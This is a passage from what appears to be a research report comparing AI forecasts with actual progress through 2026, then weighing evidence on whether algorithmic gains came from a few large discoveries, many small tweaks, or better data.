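Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress even after earlier misses. In 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared some of the panel's forecasts, and his own, with the results. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members did. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath,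 a set of very hard maths problems with known answers, and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score was 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems, he predicted 23 per cent by the end of 2026, but the best model had already scored 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success, a stricter standard than the usual 50 per cent. The best model's time horizon was an hour and a half at the time of the LEAP survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, and Todd reports that a model reached 3 hours in April.

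### The mathematics results of 2026

The largest errors concerned famous open problems. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a survey of AI researchers that the research project AI Impacts ran in December 2024. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a long-standing maths problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Scientific American reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's model had settled one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that the proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next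 day.

LEAP's experts came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their median forecast as a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the middle half of the answers ranged from 30 to 81 per cent. Someone who gave the median answer would have been surprised less by the event than by its date. If the 60 per cent is spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040, the chance of success in the first year is only 4 per cent.

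In about November 2025, the typical forecast in *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, was that the next Millennium problem would be solved in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. The 2059 date came from only 21 people. A separate Metaculus question about these problems, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), had a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters, but it also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which takes time.

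The forecast date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis moved earlier during 2026 but was still years too late. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that days before the proof the forecast was 2035, and that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. By then OpenAI had released 722 AI-written manuscripts on open problems, so both forecasters and mathematicians had seen how strong the systems were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that many users don't update their forecasts, so forecasters' real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

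A few people had become more careful. At a dinner the evening before the announcement, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years off. He recalls answering that nobody should be sure of such things any more (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He explained that he had wrongly expected a long gap between AI solving hard problems whose answers someone already knows, like those in FrontierMath, and solving problems that need a new idea. The gap was less than a year.

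### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts have asked researchers since 2016 when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Mowshowitz notes in *AI Impacts Survey* that the answers moved oddly. The year by which researchers gave this a 50 per cent chance went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, and then to 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reached some milestones within months that researchers had expected to take years.

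Before that, researchers' forecasts had not moved steadily earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a follow-up survey of some of Grace's 2016 respondents in late 2019, after GPT-2 had come out earlier that year. Their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to mean much.

A forecast date in the 2040s can't be scored yet, but there are reasons to doubt that it is very informative. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace's team asked some of the 2023 respondents when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, which ought to be no harder than carrying out every task. Their answer was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 answer for tasks. Quoting 2047 as AI researchers' view means picking the earlier of two contradictory answers. Question wording also caused a problem for LEAP. According to a discussion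 of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report because a question about how other panellists would answer had been treated as a question about probability.

The most quoted evidence of doubt about scaling comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Its panel on the future of AI research surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and published the results in March 2025. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

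The question had no date and "current approaches" is vague, so the answers were not a forecast that progress would stop. Someone who expected a new kind of training to succeed within three years could have answered "very unlikely", and so could someone who expected no success this century. Reasoning models were six months old at the time, and respondents could count them as a current approach or as a departure from one. Most of these researchers, 76 per cent, did think something was missing that had yet to be discovered, and no result so far has proved them right or wrong.

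### Forecasts that were too high

For more than a decade, experts have also been too optimistic about self-driving cars. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with a handful of cars and an employee in each.

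Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because software would do better within five years. In May 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of reading images. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, and the rest has taken longer to automate.

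Researchers also had trouble forecasting progress in robotics. Respondents to Grace's 2016 survey expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but nobody had built one by then.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The four misses were Hinton's forecast, Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's claim that it would write 90 per cent of code within that year, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's claim that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Todd judges company leaders less harshly and says that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

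Some careful forecasts have also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described a rapid rise to superintelligence and made many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75. The scenario had AI scoring 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5. Respondents to the survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected 88 per cent by the end of the year, and the best model got 81. However, they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

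GPT-5 disappointed people in a different way. GPT-4 had been a huge improvement on GPT-3, and many users expected GPT-5 to be another. When it came out in August 2025, much of the reaction was that little had changed. GPT-5 scored a large 24 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but only 3 above o3, which had come out in April, because OpenAI had already released most of the improvement in models with other names. At the pace of the time, four months should have brought a gain of nearly five points, but the score's margin of error could easily account for the small shortfall.

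### Predictions that progress would stall

In March 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that larger models were getting more fluent without becoming reliable or truthful. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. As a forecast of what deep learning could do next, the essay was soon proved wrong. Minerva followed in June, ChatGPT in November and GPT-4 in March 2023.

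Marcus correctly predicted that models would remain unreliable, and they still state falsehoods with confidence. In early 2024 he also predicted that GPT-5 would either not arrive that year or be disappointing. It did not arrive, but OpenAI released o1 and announced o3 that year. His views on mathematics have held up less well. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. In 2025 the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted major AI advances in mathematics, and Todd notes that Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

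The next prediction of a stall came from journalists, who had better sources. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg published similar reports within days, and Bloomberg's also covered Google and Anthropic. The reports were right about Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5, and the company's own loss record later confirmed them.

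Many readers took the reports to mean that AI was slowing down, even though the best models' benchmark scores were then rising faster than before. The Reuters report also said that companies were turning to models that think for longer, and OpenAI announced o3 five weeks later. Extrapolating the benchmark scores would have given a better forecast than knowing only the pretraining results, even exactly.

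Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told a conference in December 2024 that the world had reached "peak data". He said that pretraining "as we know it" would end because there is only one internet, and he expected agents, synthetic data and longer thinking to take over. Two of these have clearly become more important. His prediction about pretraining is harder to judge. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell clearly in 2026, so pretraining was still improving, but the company hasn't published what it trained on. If much of the gain came from text written by models, Sutskever was right that pretraining as researchers knew it would end.

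### Who foresaw the gains from scale

Some people expected these gains early. In May 2020, just after GPT-3's release, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in "The Scaling Hypothesis" that larger networks trained on more varied data would keep acquiring more sophisticated abilities without fundamentally new designs. Most researchers at the time considered this naive.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a more specific guess in a 2019 post that Häggström quotes. GPT-2 couldn't reliably count past five, and Alexander expected it to fail at adding 4,008 and 2,006. He thought a very similar program with a thousand times the data and compute would succeed. A year later GPT-3, with a few hundred times GPT-2's compute, got about a quarter of four-digit additions right.

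OpenAI's early staff risked more on the idea of scaling than bloggers did, because they committed their careers and the company's money to it. Amodei, who worked there before co-founding Anthropic, has described an internal document from 2017 in which he argued that clever methods mattered much less than compute, plenty of varied data, and an objective that could keep scaling. He later said the objective could be predicting text or earning rewards through reinforcement learning.

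That comes close to predicting reasoning models, though it leaves out how they work and when they would arrive. In his essay, Gwern expected reasoning to come mainly from pretraining. The clearest public forecast came from Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that search before they act. When he joined OpenAI in July 2023, he wrote that a general version of such search could bring huge gains. He said answers might cost a thousand times more, but people would pay that for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI previewed o1 fourteen months later. Brown was forecasting the success of his own project, so he knew more than outsiders and had reason to be hopeful.

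None of these people published a probability, so nobody can measure their calibration. People in 2019 held many other confident views about what would work next, and few people now look up the ones that failed. Even so, the believers in scale were right for most of a decade about a claim their colleagues rejected, which is hard to attribute to luck. Their record is good evidence that they understood the direction of progress, but weak evidence that they could predict a particular method.

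### What the record shows about calibration

Forecasters clearly tend to underestimate benchmark scores. In the Hypermind contest, the tournament and LEAP, the largest errors on language and mathematics were underestimates. All three fixed their questions in advance, so they could not leave out forecasts that turned out badly. Forecasts about the wider world do not share this bias. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

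The tournament's results also suggest that experts did better on AI partly because they tend to expect fast progress in their own field. For 2024, the superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, and the experts predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million, so the optimism that helped the experts on AI made them less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

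Selective memory makes the record look more one-sided than it is. People mention the MATH forecast far more often than the one about altered images from the same contest. Many commentators quoted the 2035 forecast for the Riemann hypothesis after the proof. Metaculus users had also forecast a solution to P versus NP, another Millennium problem, for 2072, but that forecast is rarely mentioned because it hasn't failed. The choice of questions also skews the record. Researchers build benchmarks around things that models can't yet do but might learn, so scores have more room to beat expectations than to fall short of them. AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite bias because it collects the most prominent predictions, which are mostly promises.

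Forecasters can also be surprised without a breakthrough. In the tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because he expected the faster progress after 2024 to fall back towards the old rate, which it didn't. Anyone who expects a steady trend to slow will be surprised every year that it continues, even if researchers discover nothing important. In contrast, new methods produced much of the 2022 jump on MATH. A count of surprises includes both kinds, so it is weak evidence of how often discoveries happen.

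Forecasters also learn from their errors. The superforecasters were the most sceptical group in the 2022 tournament, but in LEAP's recent survey their median date for an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. If forecasts now take full account of past errors, the next error is as likely to overestimate progress as to underestimate it. Forecasts may not have adjusted that far yet. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions from January of that year, and its author's separate forecast for the time horizon already looked too cautious by early March. Forecasters can also overcorrect. In the week after the Riemann proof, a betting market's price for a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to over 50, which Mowshowitz calls an overreaction.

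All these surprises came while developers were increasing their training compute several-fold every year. If that growth slows, someone who learned from 2022 and 2026 to add a few points to every forecast could make the same mistake as the forecasters of 2021, who relied too much on the recent past.

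## Measuring algorithmic progress: a few large discoveries or many small ones

A better test than counting surprises is to measure how much training compute new methods have saved and trace the saving to particular methods. Published attempts have reached different answers. Gundlach and colleagues attribute nearly nine tenths of the saving between 2012 and 2023 to two discoveries. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, credit better data with most of the gains since 2019. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, most of the speedup has come from minor tweaks. All three findings can be right, because they start from different models, apply to different scales and count different things as progress.

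### Estimates from published models

Researchers measure a new method's compute-equivalent gain directly by training models of several sizes with both the old method and the new one. They plot loss against compute for each method, then compare how much compute each needs to reach a chosen loss.

Doing this for a decade of methods is slow and expensive, so most estimates use existing models. Analysts work out how much of the improvement came from extra compute and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth that extra inputs don't explain. The remainder includes better data, better algorithms, and any error in estimating the effect of compute.

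*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known estimate. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, and fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which the effective value of each parameter and training token grows at a constant annual rate. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 22,000. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same years.

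In this analysis, the transformer produced a 7.2-fold gain, with a range of 3.3 to 46. Because gains multiply, analysts use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the total. For example, if a tenfold gain and a hundredfold gain combine into a thousandfold gain, the tenfold gain counts as a third of the total. By this measure, the transformer provided about a fifth of the progress.

Progress looks smooth partly because the formula assumes a constant yearly rate, so it cannot show whether progress came in jumps. Variants in which the exponents changed over time fitted about as well. No two models in the collection differ in efficiency by close to 22,000 times. Compute and methods also improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

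Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also points out that estimates can be biased if the quality of a company's methods affects how much data it uses. If companies with better methods use less data and still reach a low loss, the fit underestimates the value of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If they use more data, the bias is reversed. Ho's team estimated a data exponent of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37, so Whitfill's first guess is that the rate of progress is overstated about ninefold. Correcting for that would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years.

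The ninefold figure is probably too high. Anson Ho's preferred formula has no floor, which lowers the fitted exponent, as it did for Kaplan's team. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

Other estimates do not narrow the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses capability scores instead of loss, and Epoch AI lists its results as a sixfold gain a year by one method and twentyfold by another. Across all the studies Ho reviewed, the error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own guess is tenfold, including post-training. Estimates can also vary with the accuracy target. For image classifiers, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy and about 20 days at 88 per cent.

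### How one improvement can be worth 1.1 or 4

Most of these estimates assume that a new method multiplies effective compute by the same amount in small and large training runs. The table shows what can happen when that amount changes with scale. In this example, a company discovers a method in the first year, then increases its training compute tenfold every year without discovering any others. The figures are invented, with the gains in the first and last rows taken from an example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026).

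| Year | Compute used with the new method (FLOP) | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 |
| 2 | 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 |
| 3 | 10²² | 1.8 × 10²² | 1.8 |
| 4 | 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 |
| 6 | 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 |

An exponent 11 per cent higher, such as 0.0556 instead of 0.0500, is enough to produce this. There was one discovery, and after that the company only bought more computers. But an analyst who compared each year's model with the old method would see efficiency rise by 29 per cent a year and might infer a steady stream of small discoveries. If the company had stayed at 10²⁰ FLOP, the efficiency gain would still be a factor of 1.1.

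Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Ho's eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind. Developers switched to transformers around 2018. The advantage of transformers over older designs grew as developers trained larger ones, and Ho's estimate includes that growth as new progress.

### Retraining the older designs

Gundlach and colleagues tested the idea by training the older designs. They began with small changes, replacing one component at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They then measured how much extra compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

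| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding each token's position | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| The best learning-rate schedule instead of the worst | under 1.05 |

The combined gain from several changes can also be smaller than the product of their separate gains. The team reversed four changes at once to approximate a transformer from 2017. The separate measurements predicted that the modern version would be better by a factor of 3.55, but the actual factor was 1.33. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where the old part does worse than it did among parts of its own age. Multiplying the gains from a long list of published improvements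 will therefore tend to overestimate the total.

The larger effect appeared when they trained each design at a range of sizes. Loss above an estimated floor of 1.9 fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.067 for the older LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer had therefore changed the slope much more than six years of tweaks to the transformer had. At these exponents, each tenfold increase in the modern transformer's training compute multiplies its efficiency advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

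The team extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, they estimate that switching from the LSTM to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Moving from Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Hoffmann's reduced it by another factor of 3.7, assuming that developers had been following Kaplan. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6, which includes a factor of 2, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models. The total is a factor of about 3,360, and the transformer and the new split account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only a factor of 20, which is less than hardware improves in a decade.

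### How far the extrapolation holds

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* overstates the evidence when it credits Gundlach's team with showing "conclusively" that past progress was biased towards large scales. The team's total depends on extending the curves from very small models by about five orders of magnitude. When the team recalculated it with the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP the same, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

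The published figure has also changed, from more than 20,000 at about 10²³ FLOP in an early version of the work to 6,930 in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference. The share they assign to the two large changes has stayed close to 90 per cent, so it is better supported than the total. They also accept that a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs.

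There is independent evidence that the transformer was a large advance. Ho and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison on English-to-French translation in which a transformer matched an older recurrent design with 61 times less compute. That is much closer to the factor of 77 from Gundlach's curves at 2017 compute levels than to the 7.2 from Ho's own fit. A factor of 61 meets this report's definition of a breakthrough, even without extrapolating to 2023.

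Gundlach's list may also leave out a third large discovery, mixture-of-experts models, which the team treated as worth a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found much larger gains, sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and twentyfold at 10²⁰. The estimates disagree badly, but both suggest that the gain grows with compute.

Small experiments can miss other gains. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests Canon layers, an addition to the transformer that mixes each token's numbers with those of its neighbours. In earlier experiments, with 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, the benefit was generally smaller than the difference between two random seeds. With at least ten times as many tokens and a better corpus, models with Canon layers did better in every matched comparison. The researchers cannot tell whether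 the extra tokens or the better text made the difference. Either way, a university team that ran only the earlier experiments would have had good reason to give up on the idea.

### The contribution of better data

Gundlach's team measured loss on one dataset, so they could not test the effect of better data. Beren Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data, though he conceded that he was relying on experience rather than detailed evidence.

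To run the experiment, Patel and Han chose a published recipe for building and training a model for each year from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. They also chose public text collections for the same years, ranging from OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's training data, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because comparing loss would have favored models whose training data resembled the test text.

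At the largest compute budget, six years of better data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Together that is a 44-fold gain, or 1.9-fold a year, with data contributing about two thirds of it on a log scale. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent. Adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so newer text helped even with older recipes.

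The main objection is that their experiments were small. Chinchilla used about 59,000 times as much compute as their largest runs. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits from training on only the best text, while a large one can train on almost everything. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample after enough passes over it. Some of these larger models even improved when the researchers added web pages with the words in random order.

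Developers still have reason to filter. Mohri and colleagues project that for a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text might start to outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP, well over a million times Chinchilla's compute. The value of strict filtering probably declines gradually as compute grows towards that level. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that on one collection it was best to keep the top 3 per cent of the text for small runs and, by projection, the top 10 per cent at 10²³ FLOP. On another collection the projected figure was 30 per cent.

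Scale could also make the data gains larger simply because the newer collections are bigger, regardless of how they were filtered. OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, has only about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion, so OpenWebText was big enough for Patel and Han's experiment. A run of 10²³ FLOP needs about 580 billion, which would mean reading OpenWebText 64 times. By Muennighoff's formula, repetition can never make a text worth more than about 16 times its length, so the newer collections would easily outperform OpenWebText at that scale.

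The benchmarks are a weaker point because they are easy and multiple-choice scores are noisy. Developers of newer training datasets also often select educational text, which resembles exam questions, a problem Hans Gundlach raises in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. A reproduction of the largest GPT-2 model matched the original's score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings, with under 30 billion tokens of educational web pages. The original probably used about 100 billion tokens. Gundlach suspects that the new text may be closer to what HellaSwag tests, and he notes that the original run probably went over the same pages many times. He guesses that better quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, would account for a factor of 2 to 4.

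Gains from better data can also depend on compute that isn't counted. Developers now train models partly on text written by larger models. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger BERT with 3 per cent of its training compute. That saving of over thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

Patel and Han think research on models mattered mainly because it made enormous runs possible, by preventing crashes and fitting the work into memory. Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of this contribution, because if the old method fails above a certain size, no amount of compute lets it match the new one, and the gain has no finite value.

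### The NanoGPT speedrun

All these studies reconstruct progress after the fact. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has recorded it step by step since May 2024. Contestants race to train a model of GPT-2's smallest size, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Every record comes with its code. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. On average, each record cut the previous time by less than 5 per cent.

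METR (2026) classified each record by how hard the idea was to find and where it came from. Shallow changes, such as installing a newer version of the software, and moderate ones, such as increasing the batch size in three stages, together produced a factor of about 21. The gains multiply, so the deeper ideas contributed a factor of only about 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, the shallow and moderate changes account for almost nine tenths of the progress, which is close to the reverse of Gundlach's result.

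One of the deeper ideas was the Muon optimizer, which set the third record. METR calls it a breakthrough because developers of much larger models adopted it, but that standard differs from the one used here. Later contestants invented a new form of attention and a way to give the model information about pairs of adjacent tokens.

The contestants' 31-fold improvement in under two years came largely from ideas developed outside the contest. The starting program reproduced a 2019 design, and most of the first 20 records used techniques that researchers had already published. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas taken directly from elsewhere, 3.0 to adaptations and only 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest. Gundlach spreads the improvement over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year.

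The rules of the contest favour small steps. Everyone must use the same data and roughly the same size of model, so better text cannot help, and an idea that helps only in huge runs looks like a minor tweak or a failure. The method in the invented table, worth 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a large one, would set at most one modest record here. Some of the winning tricks may also work only at this size. Gundlach found similar but slightly smaller overall gains on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and none that clearly grew with scale. The public record also leaves out failed attempts, so it shows how much the successful ideas helped but not how hard they were to find.

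### Combining the results

The findings are more consistent than they first appear. The next table shows Gundlach's gains multiplied by Patel and Han's gain from data, along with each part's share of the combined gain on a log scale, starting from either the LSTM or an early transformer.

| Source of gain | Factor | Share, starting from the LSTM | Share, starting from the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
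| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 55% | |
| Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 12% | 28% |
| Other changes to models and training | 2.6 | 9% | 20% |
| Better data | 12 | 23% | 52% |

This arithmetic is rough, because the first three factors are for loss at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and the last is for benchmark scores at 10¹⁹ FLOP. But it shows how much the answer depends on the starting date. If we start in 2012, a single discovery, the transformer, accounts for more than half the progress, and its share is still 46 per cent if we use the translation result of 61 instead of 352. Patel and Han started in 2019, when the transformer was already part of the baseline, so data is the largest item in their period.

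The data gain came from years of work on collecting web pages, extracting their text, removing duplicates and training classifiers to pick out the useful pages, not from a single discovery. So the large discoveries made the scaling curve steeper, while many smaller improvements shifted it. How important each kind looks therefore depends on the size of the training run.

Large discoveries that depend on scale cannot explain all recent progress, though. In early 2026 Ho observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Discoveries that depend on scale yield no further gains if training runs stay the same size, so he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. The table also omits reasoning models, because Gundlach's study stops in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved performance as much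 as a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, which would add another large discovery to the table.

### What companies measure in private

Everything above concerns published methods, and the leading companies stopped publishing most of theirs several years ago. The best public hint about the unpublished ones is a 2025 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which Byrnes quotes. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get more from its compute. Most improve efficiency by about 1.2-fold, some by about twofold, and "every once in a while" one does so by about tenfold. He guessed that the combined gain had reached about fourfold a year.

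If gains multiplied cleanly, eight 1.2-fold improvements in a year would produce a fourfold gain, and a single tenfold improvement would exceed twelve of them combined. Amodei's description therefore allows for both many small improvements and a few large ones. He did not say how many tenfold improvements there were, so outsiders cannot tell which kind has contributed more.

Byrnes doubts the fourfold rate. Apart from the transformer and Hoffmann's correction, he can find less than a tenfold improvement in the core training method since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He suspects that companies count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster runs at 40 per cent of its capacity instead of 60. If engineers get it back to 60, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider would already have counted the new chips at full value. Byrnes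 acknowledges that he has never trained a language model, and Amodei can see results that Byrnes cannot.

Davidson proposes a way to measure the effect of new ideas separately from the effect of larger training runs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company trains its 2026 model with three times the compute of its 2025 model, and that the 2025 method would have needed ten times the 2025 compute to match it. The new method then appears to be 3.3 times as efficient (10 divided by 3). Suppose the company also trains a model with the 2026 method using only the 2025 amount of compute, and the 2025 method needs 2.5 times that amount to match it. The new ideas alone then account for a 2.5-fold gain. A company with good scaling curves could calculate the real figures with one extra training run using the previous year's amount of compute.

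## Arguments from history about how many discoveries remain

Measurements can show how much past discoveries were worth, but not how many are left, so people estimate that number from the history of AI and other technologies. The simplest approach is to count the breakthroughs so far and assume they will keep coming at the same rate.

### A constant rate of discovery

In *There are no new ideas in AI*, a 2025 essay in Freethink, the AI researcher Jack Morris counts four breakthroughs. Deep neural networks became widely used after one called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Google published the transformer in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. The first reasoning model came out in 2024. That is four breakthroughs in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026.

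Suppose that discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year that never changes. The chance of at least one in the next t years is then 1 − e^(−rt). If r is exactly 4/14, the chance for the next five years is 76 per cent. But four events are too few to pin down the rate, which could easily be half or double that. If we average over all possible rates, and treat each doubling of the rate as equally plausible beforehand, n discoveries in T years give

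P = 1 − (T/(T + t))^n

For Morris's four, P is 1 − (14/19)⁴, or about 71 per cent. The answer changes a great deal with the count.

| Discoveries counted in 14 years | Chance of another within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 46% | 66% |
| 4 | 41% | 71% | 88% |
| 20 | 93% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

A count of two includes only the transformer and reasoning models, the clearest breakthroughs in language models by the definition used here. To reach twenty, we would have to include improvements as small as the Muon optimizer. Another discovery of that size is almost certain, but it wouldn't change much. Two people who give estimates of 46 and 99.8 per cent may therefore disagree only about what counts as a breakthrough.

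Morris's period begins with AlexNet, so we shouldn't also count AlexNet as a discovery within it. That leaves three discoveries, which gives a 60 per cent chance of another in the next five years. But the list may be missing a recent one. The transformer began as a translation model and took years to show its full value, so a discovery from 2025 or 2026 could still look minor.

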